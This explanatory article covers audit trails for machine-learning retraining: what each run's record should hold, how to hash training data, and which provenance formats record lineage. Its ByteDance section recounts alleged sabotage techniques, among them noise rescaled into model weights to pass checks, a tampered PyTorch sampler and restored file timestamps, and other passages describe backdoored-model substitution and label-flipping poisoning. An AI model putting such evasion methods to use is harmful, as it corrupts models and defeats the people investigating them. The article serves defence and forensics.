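# Audit trails for machine-learning retraining: recording data, initiators and lineage so that a degraded model can be traced to its cause

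## What a retraining pipeline does, and why an unlogged run cannot be traced to anyone

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model does well on example data. The examples go out of date as fraudsters find new methods and customers pick up new habits, so many organisations retrain their deployed models on fresh data every month or every night, often with software that runs unattended. Each execution of that software is a *retraining run*, which turns data, code and settings into a new version of the model.

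A run can make the model worse. *Degradation* means a measurable loss of quality after a change, whether caused by a mistake, a shift in real-world conditions, or an attack. One such attack is *data poisoning*, in which someone deliberately inserts or alters training data to change what the model learns.

The weights are little help in telling these causes apart. Careful testing may show that a model misbehaves on certain inputs, but the weights contain no names, dates or file paths, and many different histories could have produced them. An *audit trail* keeps this history outside the weights. It consists of a *retraining record* for every run (what went in, who or what started the run, what came out) and the logs of data changes, approvals and deployments that the records refer to.

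### One run, from trigger to deployment

A hypothetical card issuer uses a classifier to flag fraudulent payments, and a pipeline retrains it every night on about 2 TB of recent transactions. The issuer judges the classifier mainly by its recall, the share of frauds it catches.

Every run has an *initiator*, the person, schedule, rule or software agent that caused it to start. In the invented example, a scheduler starts the job each night. Elsewhere, an engineer may type a command, or a monitoring rule may start a run when quality drops below a limit. Six steps follow, each of which reads inputs and writes outputs.

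| Step | Reads | Writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read data | Transaction tables and fraud labels, as they stand that night | A working copy, or nothing if training reads the tables directly |
| Prepare | Raw rows, preparation code, lookup tables such as merchant categories | Cleaned numerical columns, split into a training set and a test set |
| Train | Training set, training code, installed libraries, settings, a random seed, often the previous night's weights | New weights and a log of the training |
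| Evaluate | New weights, test set | Scores, recall among them |
| Register | New weights, scores | A stored model file and an entry in the model registry, the catalogue of versions |
| Deploy | The registry entry or the model file | The copy that the live servers load |

The training step has the most inputs, and only one of them is what people usually mean by "the data". A changed library, a changed setting or the previous night's weights can spoil a model as thoroughly as bad transactions can. If each run starts from the previous run's weights, a fault that enters on one night can persist in later models after the bad rows have gone from the tables. A model's *lineage* is the graph that links it to the data, code, runs and earlier models behind it. For a model retrained in this way, the lineage includes every earlier night's run.

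A card issuer learns of many frauds only when a customer disputes a charge, which may take weeks, so a payment that the table lists as legitimate on Monday may be relabelled as fraud later in the month. The same query therefore returns different data on different days, even when nobody has done anything wrong.

Two cryptographic tools help to establish such a history. A *hash function* computes a short string of fixed length, the *digest*, from a file of any length. In practice, changing any byte of the file changes the digest, so two people can check that they hold the same 2 TB by comparing one line of text. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The digest identifies the data, and the signature ties a statement about them to a key and, through the key, to whoever controlled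 it.

### Repudiation

At run 412, the staff of the invented card issuer notice that recall has fallen from 91.0% to 89.2%. Of every 10,000 frauds, the model now misses 1,080, up from 900, an increase of a fifth. The staff know that run 380 was good, so something changed in the 32 runs from 381 to 412, or in the world outside them. Suppose they suspect an engineer who had access to the labels, and he says he never changed them.

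Security engineers call this problem *repudiation*, which means that someone denies an action they took and no evidence exists to refute the denial. It is the R in STRIDE, a checklist of six threat classes from Microsoft in the late 1990s that designers use to work out what could go wrong with a system. When someone tampers with a model, which is another threat on the list, repudiation makes it harder to establish who did it. It also harms innocent people, because a team that cannot refute a false denial usually cannot clear someone it has wrongly accused.

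Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, blog posts by a security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi, includes a worked example of this threat using a small image classifier called Husky AI. In a 2020 post, an attacker named Mallory replaces the model file with a backdoored one, which has hidden behaviour that the attacker chose, and then denies doing it.

The post's remedy is auditd, a Linux background program that logs access to chosen files. One command sets a watch on the model file for reads, writes and attribute changes (the post glosses the last as "append") and attaches a searchable tag to each entry. The researcher then copied the model file to a temporary directory and searched the log for the tag. The entry recorded the time to the millisecond, the account name, the program that copied the file and the directory it ran from. The post also recommends sending such entries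 quickly to another machine, since an intruder may try to delete the local ones.

This is a good measure that takes little effort, and it would make Mallory's denial harder to sustain, though how much harder depends on the account. The sample entry records the account "ubuntu", the default on Ubuntu's cloud machines. If five engineers log in as "ubuntu", an investigator can't tell from the entry which of them was using the account. The entry also lacks a digest of the file's contents, so the investigator would learn that a program opened the model for writing, but not what it changed.

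A more basic difficulty with retrained models is that file auditing does little against someone who changes the pipeline's inputs, though it catches someone who bypasses the pipeline. Mallory's write to the Husky AI file stands out because nobody had reason to touch that file. In the invented card-fraud pipeline, however, the training job replaces the model every night, and a run on poisoned data produces the same log entry as a run on clean data.

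### How the evidence disappears

Suppose the hypothetical pipeline keeps only what its programs need to run. Its ordinary operation then destroys evidence without anyone having to do so deliberately.

The training data are lost first. Each night's job reads a moving window of transactions from tables that other systems update in place. By the next morning, those systems have corrected some labels, added new rows and dropped the oldest ones. There is no *snapshot*, a fixed, retrievable copy or version of the data exactly as one run read it. If someone changed 3,000 labels on the afternoon before run 395 and restored them the next morning, the tables show no sign of the change at run 412.

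The pipeline also fails to record who started each run. All runs start under one service account, which belongs to a program, and several engineers know its password. The platform may well log each start, but always under the same name, so a run that an engineer starts by hand with altered settings looks just like a scheduled one.

The deployment step also writes each new model over a file called "latest", so only one version exists at a time. The staff could have narrowed the search by scoring the models from runs 381 to 411 on one fixed test set to see where recall drops, but those models are gone. The model from run 380 is gone too, so all the staff know for certain is a date.

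Randomness in training obscures much of the remaining evidence of what degraded a model. Training usually starts from random numbers and shuffles the examples. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, can also add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce models with slightly different recall.

Measured recall is subject to sampling error. If a test set contains *n* frauds and the true recall is *p*, the standard error of the measured recall is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.91 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 0.9 percentage points, so two nights with separate test sets of that size would differ by 1.8 points or more about one time in six by chance. With 10,000 frauds in the test set, the standard error shrinks to about 0.3 points, and a sudden fall of 1.8 points is easy to detect. But if the same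 fall is spread evenly over 32 runs, it amounts to less than 0.06 points a night, too little for any single night's evaluation to detect. A patient attacker can exploit this, and a slow error in an upstream system produces the same curve by accident.

### Innocent causes with the same symptom

Recall can fall without anyone being at fault, even when every part of the pipeline works as its designers intended. The most commonly suspected cause is drift, a change in the world that the data describe. If fraudsters move from large purchases in shops to small ones online, for example, recall falls because the training data contain few examples of the new pattern.

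A labelling error can do the same. Perhaps the team that handles disputes adopts a new form, and for three weeks the import job files confirmed frauds under "other", which the training code treats as legitimate. The model then learns that such payments are fine. An attacker who wanted the model to ignore those payments would make the same edit to the same rows, so inspecting the rows cannot show whether the cause was a mistake or an attack.

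Code bugs form the third group. A developer applies a currency conversion twice, or a library upgrade changes a default setting, and the training job still finishes without an error message.

Each of these causes produces the same recall of 89.2%. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what changed, when, under whose account, and which runs read the changed version. Even the simplest check for drift, scoring the old model on the new transactions, is possible only if someone kept the old model. Until the innocent explanations are ruled out, a guilty person can offer any of them.

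Large training jobs often fail for ordinary reasons. The abstract of *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes failures as prevalent at the scale of tens of thousands of GPUs, such as errors in CUDA (Nvidia's software layer for GPUs), NaN ("not a number") values and jobs that hang. An engineer who sees a job die in such a cluster would reasonably suspect hardware before sabotage.

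### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has been in a dispute with a former intern since 2024 over interference with its model training. The case involves research jobs, not nightly retraining of a deployed model, but it is useful here because the parties disagree about what one person changed, for how long, and who was harmed.

ByteDance made its first public statement on 19 October 2024. In Futurism's English wording, the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in the commercial technology team. The company had dismissed him that August. According to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a Taiwanese news report, ByteDance said in an internal notice of 5 November that the intern, unhappy with how the team allocated resources, had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack the team's training jobs.

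The company then sued him in Beijing. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that it sought 8 million yuan and a public apology. Unnamed company insiders cited by 聯合新聞網 said he had repeatedly denied the attack, blamed another intern and even complained to the police about false rumours. They said his denials were a reason for the lawsuit.

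Social media posts in October 2024 made much larger claims, of more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of ten million dollars or more. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its formal commercial projects, online business or large models. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, attributes the loss to the posts and reports the company's denial, but the headline above the article presents $10 million in damages as a fact. ByteDance has also not confirmed the claim that one of its engineering teams had been unable to find the cause of the faults.

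A court has since ruled. The text of the judgment is not public, but Bloomberg saw a ruling and reported on it in October 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, the court found a breach of contract, ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan and declared his wages forfeit. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) adds that this was a first-instance decision, that the court rejected the 8 million yuan tort claim and the demand for an apology, and that ByteDance has appealed. The appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

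The former intern, Tian Keyu, gave his account in a podcast released on 12 October 2026. He admitted interfering with another intern's work but rejected the word "poisoning". He said he had asked GPT to write a program that would stop or hang the other intern's jobs, and had run it manually about five times in about ten days. He said he did this because the intern had been occupying other people's GPUs and killing their jobs, and the team's leader had not dealt with complaints. He also said he had never been short of computing power himself and had not touched anyone else's experiments.

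He also denied ever shifting the blame to someone else, which contradicts what insiders said in 2024. According to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), he said in the interview that he went to the police to find out who had written the posts about him.

Several former colleagues dispute this in a document that carries their names. They say the sabotage began in March 2024, continued until the end of July, and targeted the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. 凤凰网科技 checked the GitHub pages of three of the people named and found that they included former ByteDance interns, two of whom are joint first authors on the Goku paper. This supports the document's claimed authorship more than its allegations. 字母榜 notes that no court is known to have upheld the allegations.

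The colleagues allege that Tian went well beyond stopping jobs. They say Tian mixed random noise into the team's copy of the weights for T5, a language model that LlamaGen used to process text prompts, and then rescaled them to their original overall magnitude so that a check on it would find nothing odd. The trouble stopped when the team downloaded a fresh copy, but at the time nobody found out why. Comparing a digest of the working copy with a digest of the published file would have shown the difference at once.

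The colleagues also allege tampering with the part of PyTorch, a widely used training library, that divides examples among the processes of a large job. Normally every process shuffles the full list with the same random seed and then takes its own share, so the shares do not overlap. In the altered version, each process took its seed from the clock, to the nanosecond. The shuffles no longer matched, so some examples could reach several processes while others reached none, and nobody could repeat a run exactly to look for the fault. The colleagues add that the installation script restored the altered files' modification times, owners and permissions, so anyone who checked the dates would have concluded that the files were old.

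According to the colleagues' account, team members found strange code in the PyTorch installation on one machine on 30 July 2024. The machine's login history listed two people, its owner and Tian. When the team's leader asked Tian about the code, he replied that he had only wanted to study it. The team had a record of who had logged in to the machine but not of who had edited the file, and it set the matter aside for the day. On 31 July another member found a collection of scripts in Tian's personal directory, with names such as kill.py and clip_grad.py, and the team spent the day matching them against months of unexplained failures.

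## What one retraining record should contain

If the ByteDance team had kept digests of the library files that each job loaded, it could have searched for the jobs that used an altered copy of PyTorch. A retraining record holds facts of this kind for every run. An investigator should be able to list every difference between a good run and a bad one from their records.

### What went into the run

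Each record needs a run identifier and the run's start and end times. These show which run produced a given model, and whether that run came before or after a suspicious login or data edit. Sequential identifiers are better than random ones because a gap in the numbers reveals a missing record.

The digest of the data snapshot identifies the data the run read, but nobody can recover the data from it, so the record must also give the snapshot's location. The held-out test set, the examples that training never sees, needs its own digest. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether recall fell because the model got worse or because that run's test set was harder. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the industry coalition C2PA, describes separate digests for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset. It warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering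 with this split or with the order in which training reads the data.

Training rarely uses a whole snapshot. In the invented example, frauds are rare, so the team keeps all of them but only one in 50 of the other payments. The record should contain these sampling and filtering rules and the number of rows before and after applying them. The counts help show whether payments disappeared during preparation. Someone can remove payments at this stage by editing one filter, without changing the snapshot.

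The record needs the Git commit hash, which identifies the saved version of the code. The hash doesn't cover uncommitted edits, so the pipeline should not start if it finds any. The record also needs the final configuration values that training used, because a setting typed on the command line can override the one in the file. An investigator can then check whether the code or settings differed between the good model and the bad one.

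Pipelines often run inside a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. The record should identify the container image by its digest rather than by a tag such as "latest", which anyone with sufficient access can point at a different image. It should also list the library versions, to show whether an upgrade came just before the model's performance fell. Version numbers would probably not have exposed the tampering that the colleagues allege took place at ByteDance, because editing an installed file does not change the version number. A digest of the installed files, computed as the run starts, would have exposed it.

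Random seeds and hardware details (the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the driver version) help show whether a bad result was due to chance. If recall was poor, an engineer can repeat the run with the same seeds to see whether the problem recurs, then with other seeds to see how much recall normally varies.

If a run starts from earlier weights, the record should also include the digest of that parent model, so that an investigator can trace a fault from one night's run to the previous night's. C2PA similarly advises that each checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training, should list the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as its ingredients. The parent-model field should cover every model the run loads, including any that only processes inputs, as T5 did for LlamaGen.

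### Who started it, and what came out

The *initiator* field shows whether a run was scheduled or started by an engineer. The account that ran the job should have a separate field, because many initiators can share one service account. How the pipeline identifies the initiator matters as much as recording it, because a name that anyone can type in is poor evidence.

The *approver* is the person or rule that allowed the model into production. In a nightly pipeline it is usually a rule, so the record should give the rule's version and the person responsible for it. Otherwise an investigator cannot find out who decided that a recall of 89.2% was good enough.

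Evaluation results show whether the fall was already visible on the night of retraining. The record should include results for important groups of payments, and the number of frauds in the test set so that readers can calculate the standard error. If recall falls by 18 points in a group that makes up a tenth of all frauds, overall recall falls by only 1.8 points, which is the entire fall in the invented example.

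An investigator can use the digest of the output model to check that the file on the servers is the one the run produced. The file that Mallory substituted for the Husky AI model would fail that check. The investigator can then use the time and place of deployment to find which payments the model scored, and so which customers a bad model may have affected.

The last field is the digest of the previous record, which makes it possible to detect whether someone has altered or removed an earlier one. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), which describes an Intel system for recording how a model was made, uses a related link in which each record contains the digests of the records for the run's inputs. These links follow lineage, so they do not protect the record of a failed run, from which no later model descends. Chronological links do protect that record, and Atlas protects it by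 keeping its records in an append-only log.

### The six training claims of Tan and colleagues

The closest published list comes from Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, who want organisations to check signed claims about a language model before they admit it to a trusted environment. They name six kinds of training claim:

1. data lineage, meaning dataset identifiers, versions or digests, and sampling policies;
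2. code lineage, meaning scripts, configuration and commits;
3. a snapshot of dependencies and environment, including the container image's digest;
4. a summary of training settings, including random seeds;
5. the computing context, meaning the type of accelerator chip and the driver versions;
6. run metadata, meaning start and end times, a checksum of the training log and digests of the outputs.

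This covers most of the inputs above and usefully adds the checksum of the training log. But the list omits the initiator, the approver, the parent model, the time and place of deployment, and the digest of the previous record, and it does not mention the test set separately. A second list, of six release claims, includes an evaluation summary and a "deployment requirements" entry, but that entry covers the permissions a model needs rather than where it was installed.

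The omission makes sense because the paper mainly covers threats from models, datasets and packages that a team downloads from strangers, where the team needs to know whether a file is safe to use. The card issuer has a different problem, because its suspects have legitimate access to the pipeline. If an engineer started a run by hand with altered settings, all six claims could be true and properly signed without showing that he started it. The signature would identify whoever held the signing key, which in an automated pipeline is normally the pipeline itself.

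Tan and colleagues would also store the seeds and the computing context as hashes. This suits a company that wants to commit to its settings without publishing them. Inside the card issuer, hashes alone would be a nuisance, because two different hashes show that something changed but not what. An internal record should therefore also keep the values in readable form.

Their four-page position paper reports no measured results, so it does not show whether the six claims are enough in practice. It sets out plans to test which attacks the checks catch, how much delay they add and how much work they create for staff.

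### The record for run 397

If the invented card issuer had kept full records from the start, the record for run 397 might look like the one below. Its digests are shortened for display; a full digest from SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 64 characters.

```
RETRAINING RECORD, RUN 397 (invented example)

1. AT THE START
   run_started         2026-09-14 02:00:04 UTC
   previous_record     sha256:5b0e...c7d2  (run 396)
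   initiator           schedule "nightly-retrain", version 12
   schedule_editor     employee 20417, on 2026-08-03
   service_account     svc-retrain
   code_commit         c94e1d7...  (no unsaved edits)
   configuration       learning_rate 0.0005, passes 2,
                       batch_size 4096
   container_image     sha256:18fa...6e03
   installed_files     sha256:d270...94bb  (212 packages)
   hardware            8 x Nvidia H100, driver 580.95
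   parent_model        sha256:a6c1...3f58  (run 396)

2. BEFORE TRAINING
   inputs_fixed        2026-09-14 02:41:37 UTC
   data_snapshot       sha256:e41a...09bf  (txn-2026-09-14)
   rows_in_snapshot    4,000,000,000
   filter              drop test and duplicate payments
   rows_after_filter   3,990,000,000
   sampling            all 2,000,000 frauds, 1 in 50 of the rest
   rows_after_sampling 81,760,000
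   test_set            sha256:77c3...a15e  (400,000 rows)
   seeds               sampling 39701, split 39702, shuffle 39703

3. AFTER TRAINING
   run_ended           2026-09-14 05:03:48 UTC
   status              completed
   training_log        sha256:0c9d...b716
   recall              0.908  (9,080 of 10,000 frauds)
     online            0.896  (4,480 of 5,000)
     in shops          0.920  (4,600 of 5,000)
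   output_model        sha256:f35b...21ce

4. AT DEPLOYMENT
   approver            rule "recall at least 0.88", version 3
   rule_owner          employee 11862
   deployed            2026-09-14 05:30:00 UTC
   place               payment servers 1 to 12
```

For each field in the record for run 397, the table shows which question could not be answered without it. The last column gives what a small team needs, where "small team" means a few people whose model can do little harm.

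| Field removed | Question that nobody can then answer | Small team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run identifier and times | Did the run start before or after a label edit on 13 September? | Needed |
| Digest of the data snapshot | Is the stored copy really what run 397 read? | Needed |
| Digest of the test set | Did runs 396 and 397 face the same test? | Needed |
| Sampling and filtering rules | Why did 10 million rows drop out before sampling? | Optional if the committed code contains them |
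| Code commit and configuration | Did someone change the learning rate for one night? | Needed |
| Container image and libraries | Did this run use an altered library? | Image digest |
| Seeds and hardware | Does the same result return under the same conditions? | Seeds |
| Digest of the parent model | Did the fault arrive with the weights of run 396? | Needed if runs reuse weights |
| Initiator | Did the schedule start the run, or did a person? | Needed |
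| Approver | Which rule let the model through, and who was responsible for it? | Optional if one person does everything |
| Evaluation results | Could the staff have seen the problem on the day? | Needed |
| Digest of the output model | Are the servers using the file that the run produced? | Needed |
| Deployment time and place | Which payments did this model score? | Time only |
| Digest of the previous record | Has anyone rewritten the record of run 396? | Optional if copies go to a separate account |

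An investigator can sometimes recover a missing field from the others. The parent of run 397 is probably the output of run 396, and if the container image survives, it may contain the training code. The data and the initiator are much harder to recover, so a team that can record only some of these fields should start with those two.

Most of the small team's fields take up one line of text each. The pipeline can write them to a file automatically, and the main expense is storing the snapshots. A high-stakes system needs every field, with separate results for each group of people it affects and a deployment entry for each server. Its records should also be signed and stored where the pipeline's administrators cannot edit them.

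Spoczynski and colleagues similarly suggest that banks and hospitals might need to verify a pipeline throughout, while a research group might check it mainly when it publishes or deploys a model. The card issuer belongs with the banks because its classifier can block a customer's payment. When Spoczynski and colleagues ran preliminary tests on two language-processing models, the full Atlas system, including isolated hardware, added less than 8% overhead to training. Support for checking GPUs in this way was still limited.

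### When to write the record

The pipeline should open the record before training and close it afterwards. In the listing, it writes the first part within seconds of starting and adds the digests of the data once preparation has finished. The digests commit the team to particular inputs before anyone knows how the new model will perform, because in practice nobody can later produce different data with the same digest. This commitment is only useful if training then reads the snapshot and not the live tables. The third part closes the record. Approval and deployment come later, so they need separate entries that refer to the closed record by its digest. A model that staff withdraw and later restore will have several such entries.

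Spoczynski and colleagues follow the same order in Atlas. Their software checks the computing environment before the pipeline begins, watches the run, and signs a record at the end. They collect facts close to where each change to the model happens because they expect these to be more accurate than facts added to a finished dataset or model. Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases, which many teams already use, also collect details during the run. But Spoczynski and colleagues note that these trackers' records are typically unauthenticated, so a team with a tracker may have most of the fields but little protection against later edits.

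Suppose an engineer fills in the record for run 397 a week late, after other systems have corrected some labels. The digest of the tables no longer matches what the run read, and the container tag may point to a newer image. The engineer has to remember why the run took place, but he already knows how the model turned out and may have a reason to favor one explanation. If the model file and a snapshot survive, their digests still show what existed on the day he wrote the record, but not that run 397 used that snapshot.

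Failed and aborted runs need records too. *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, from the trade publication TechTarget, lists success or failure among the details to log for every action, along with the user or agent that started it. In a sabotage case like the one alleged at ByteDance, the failures are the main evidence. If a job stops too abruptly to close its own record, a separate program should mark the record as aborted and change nothing else in it.

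Discarding failed attempts also makes the surviving results look better than they are. Suppose someone trains 20 models whose true recall is 91%, tests each on a fresh set of 1,000 frauds, and keeps only the best. The standard error is about 0.9 points, and the highest of 20 measurements averages 1.9 standard errors above the true value, so the surviving record would show a recall about 1.7 points too high. That is nearly enough to hide the entire fall in the invented example. If all 20 records are kept, anyone can see that the result was chosen as the best of 20.

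### Formats for the record

A team can record these fields in a plain text file, and a complete record in plain text is better than a partial one in a standard format. A standard format helps when other companies or auditors must read the record with their own tools. Four formats are used widely enough to consider, and they differ most in how they record the initiator.

| Format | Current version | Inputs and outputs | Initiator | Signature |
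| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in-toto attestation | Statement version 1; each content type has its own version | Any fields the team defines, tied to the output's digest | A field the team defines | Part of the usual signed envelope |
| CycloneDX | 1.7 | Models, datasets, libraries, test results, workflow steps | A trigger type for each workflow | Optional |
| SPDX | 3.0.1; 3.1 is a release candidate | A build linked to its inputs, outputs and host; a model linked to its data | Who invoked a build, and on whose behalf | Added from outside |
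| C2PA manifest | 2.4 | Ingredients with digests | A separate identity statement | Built in |

An *attestation* is a signed statement about how something was made, tied by digest to the thing it describes. in-toto, an open-source project for securing software production, calls the statement's content the *predicate* and lets each predicate type define its own fields. Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* lists types for build histories, vulnerability scans and whole SPDX or CycloneDX documents, so a team can put one of the other formats inside an attestation. *Attestation Format*, from the security vendor Xygeni, includes types for test results and for system events during a build, both at version 0.1. Tan and colleagues chose in-toto for their training claims. Because teams can define their own predicates, in-toto is the best fit for the full list of fields, although other people's software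 cannot interpret a custom predicate without its definition.

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a *bill of materials*, a list of the parts that make up a product. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Specification* (2025) gives 1.7 as the current version of CycloneDX, dated 10 December 2025, and the CycloneDX project has said that version 2.0 is in preparation. Tan and colleagues used version 1.6 for their release claims. A CycloneDX document can describe a model with its datasets and performance figures. Its "formulation" section can describe the workflow that made the model, including whether the trigger was manual, scheduled or a call from another program. For a manual run, a team must still add the identity of the person who started it.

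SPDX has the most precise standard vocabulary for an initiator. SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines "invokedBy", which links a build to the person or program that started it, and "delegatedTo", which shows on whose behalf they acted. A nightly run could thus be recorded as invoked by the scheduler on behalf of the fraud team. The list also includes "trainedOn" and "testedOn" for a model's data, but it has no relationship for approving a model or deploying it to a server, so those events must be recorded elsewhere. SPDX has separate fields for a build's identifier, parameters, start and end times, and the digest of its configuration source.

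The Yocto Project, which makes tools for building embedded Linux systems, has code that writes both initiator relationships into its build records. The code takes the two names from the build's settings, so whoever controls the settings can enter any name.

*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first release candidate of SPDX 3.1 revises the AI and dataset sections and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) dates the candidate to 26 January and warns that features may still change before the final version. A team building now should use 3.0.1, which is also open for comment at ISO as a draft international standard, *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0*.

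C2PA's signed manifests work best for images, audio and video. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) shows how to record seeds and settings for image generation rather than model training. It does allow a manifest to refer to a training dataset by digest, and C2PA's machine-learning guidance covers recording a parent model as an ingredient.

The vendor of the software or hardware that made the manifest signs it. A separate specification, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets a named person prove control of a digital identity and state their role. Atlas uses C2PA manifests for model training, but Spoczynski and colleagues had to write about 2,300 lines of code because existing tools supported models poorly. An in-toto attestation with a custom predicate and an attached SPDX or CycloneDX list of libraries would take less work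 for the card issuer's payment tables.

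## Hashing the training data

The record for run 397 identifies 2 TB of transactions by one digest. The pipeline must compute the digest from a copy or frozen version of the data and then train on that same version, because someone could change a live table between hashing and training.

### One hash, a list or a tree

The simplest method is to run SHA-256 over the whole snapshot as a single file. This works well for a fixed dataset, but the card issuer's data change every night. The digests for runs 394, 395 and 396 would all differ even if nobody had touched an old label, so an investigator would learn almost nothing from a difference between them.

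A list of digests, one per file, shows which part of the data changed. In the invented example, 1% of the data is new each night, so the snapshot covers about 100 days at 20 GB a day. The pipeline can store one file per day, hash each file, sign a list of the file names and digests, and record the list's digest in the `data_snapshot` field. Each night, one file should appear and one should drop out. If the digest of a six-week-old file has also changed, the investigator knows which day's payments to examine.

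To build a hash tree, or Merkle tree, the pipeline hashes small pieces of the data, joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. A signature on the root covers every piece. A tree over 500,000 pieces has about 19 levels, so someone who trusts the root can check one piece with 19 other digests (608 bytes) instead of the full list.

The pieces can be as small as single rows. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) builds such a tree over about 9,600 recordings of passing vehicles. Each leaf is the digest of one recording's identifier, label, sound file and computed features. The training program recalculates the root before it loads any data and stops if the root has changed.

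Dahme also relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. The model then mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. This single-author preprint tested one small model with three random seeds, and the same number of edits would probably do much less harm to a large dataset. But the experiment shows that overall accuracy can miss an attack on a rare class. A digest would have revealed this one if the labels had been changed after hashing, because changing even one label changes the root.

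The table compares the methods for the card issuer, assuming 32 bytes per digest. The tree sizes count only the leaves; storing the inner levels too would roughly double them.

| Method | Smallest change it can locate | Size of the digests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hash over the snapshot | Something in 2 TB | 32 bytes |
| Signed list of daily files | One day's payments | 3.2 KB |
| Tree over 4 MB chunks | About 8,000 payments | 16 MB |
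| Tree over rows | One payment | 128 GB |

A tree over rows is excessive here because once an investigator has found a changed chunk, a program can compare its 8,000 rows with the earlier copy in moments. Row-level trees make more sense when an outsider needs proof about one example without seeing the others.

### VAMP, a worked design

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane describe VAMP, a complete system of this kind that they built at Microsoft by extending a system for authenticating photographs and videos. Its central object is the *manifest*, a signed file that describes a dataset, program or model and contains its digests.

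The creator of a dataset computes the digests with SHA-256 or SHA-512, writes the manifest and signs it. A certificate links the signing key to the creator's identity. Before training, the model's developer checks the signature, recalculates the digests from the data, and compares them with those in the manifest. The developer does the same for the training software. After training, the developer writes a manifest for the new model, with pointers to the manifests of everything used to produce the model.

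VAMP has four ways to bind a manifest to data:

1. A *static* binding is one digest over the whole object, for a small dataset, a program or a model.
2. A *fixed-length chunk* binding has one digest for each successive block of equal size, which suits large files and lets several processors share the work.
3. A *box-based* binding puts the digests inside the sections of a media file such as an MP4 video.
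4. An *offset-length* binding lists where each piece starts and how long it is, so the pieces can have different sizes.

Stokes and colleagues need the offset-length binding because neural networks usually learn from *minibatches*, groups of perhaps 64 examples. Rows in a text file differ in length, so 64 rows may take up more bytes in one minibatch than in the next. The binding lets the training program check each minibatch as it reads it. Because the program checks the same bytes it is about to use, the data can't change unnoticed between hashing and reading.

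Developers usually find the best minibatch size by experiment, and Stokes and colleagues acknowledge that someone must then compute a separate set of digests for every candidate size. They also assume that training shuffles whole minibatches. Many programs instead shuffle individual rows, so each pass forms new minibatches that match no stored digest. The card issuer can avoid both problems by checking 4 MB chunks as they arrive from storage and then shuffling the rows in memory.

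Inserting a manifest into a data file may break existing training code, so VAMP also allows the manifest to be a separate file stored beside the data. The manifest for `training.csv` is named `training.csv.man`. A compressed dataset has one manifest for the compressed file and another for the unpacked version, and the second manifest points to the first.

The paper describes the design but reports no hashing times or tests against attacks. It contrasts hashing with statistical detectors of poisoned data, which raise false alarms and miss some attacks. That comparison is fair for data altered after the creator signs them. However, hashing cannot detect a bad row that was already there when the creator signed, which a statistical detector may find.

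Much of the design reappears in C2PA's machine-learning guidance, which cites the paper. The guidance recommends separate manifest files for datasets, links from unpacked data to the compressed original, and manifests for chunks of streamed data. For datasets with many files, it uses a "collection data hash", a plain array of addresses and digests. One of its examples labels a digest "sha1", probably by mistake, since the same value appears elsewhere in the document as SHA-256. That label is unsafe to copy into a working system, because researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

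The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends cryptographic hashes for AI datasets and a signature on the original version. It also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, preferably with an algorithm that should withstand quantum computers.

### What hashing costs

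If one processor core can hash 2 GB per second, it needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to hash the invented issuer's 2 TB snapshot. Splitting the snapshot into 4 MB chunks produces 500,000 digests of 32 bytes each, which take up 16 MB in total.

The assumed speed is optimistic for many servers. SHA-256 runs at roughly 1 to 2 GB/s on recent processors with special instructions for it, and at a few hundred megabytes per second on those without. At 0.5 GB/s, the same job takes 67 minutes on one core. The command `openssl speed -evp sha256` measures the rate on a given machine, and a team should run it before planning a nightly schedule. Hashing in chunks also lets many cores work at once. Sixteen cores at 2 GB/s each would need only about a minute, but the storage would have to deliver 32 GB/s, so the disks or the network would usually set the limit.

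The pipeline can avoid most of this work by reusing the old digests, provided that the old chunks haven't changed. If only 1% of the data is new, it needs to hash 20 GB a night, which takes 10 seconds at the assumed speed.

This depends on where the chunks begin. If the issuer keeps the whole snapshot in one file and removes the oldest day from the front, every remaining row moves forward, the chunk boundaries fall at different points in the data, and nearly all 500,000 digests change. Storing each day in a separate file prevents this.

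Corrections to old labels also add work. If 3,000 relabelled payments are scattered at random through the snapshot, they fall in almost 3,000 different chunks, and the pipeline has to hash another 12 GB. The issuer could instead keep labels in a small separate table, linked to the payments by transaction number. The payment files would then stay the same from night to night, and an investigator could look for suspicious relabelling in one place.

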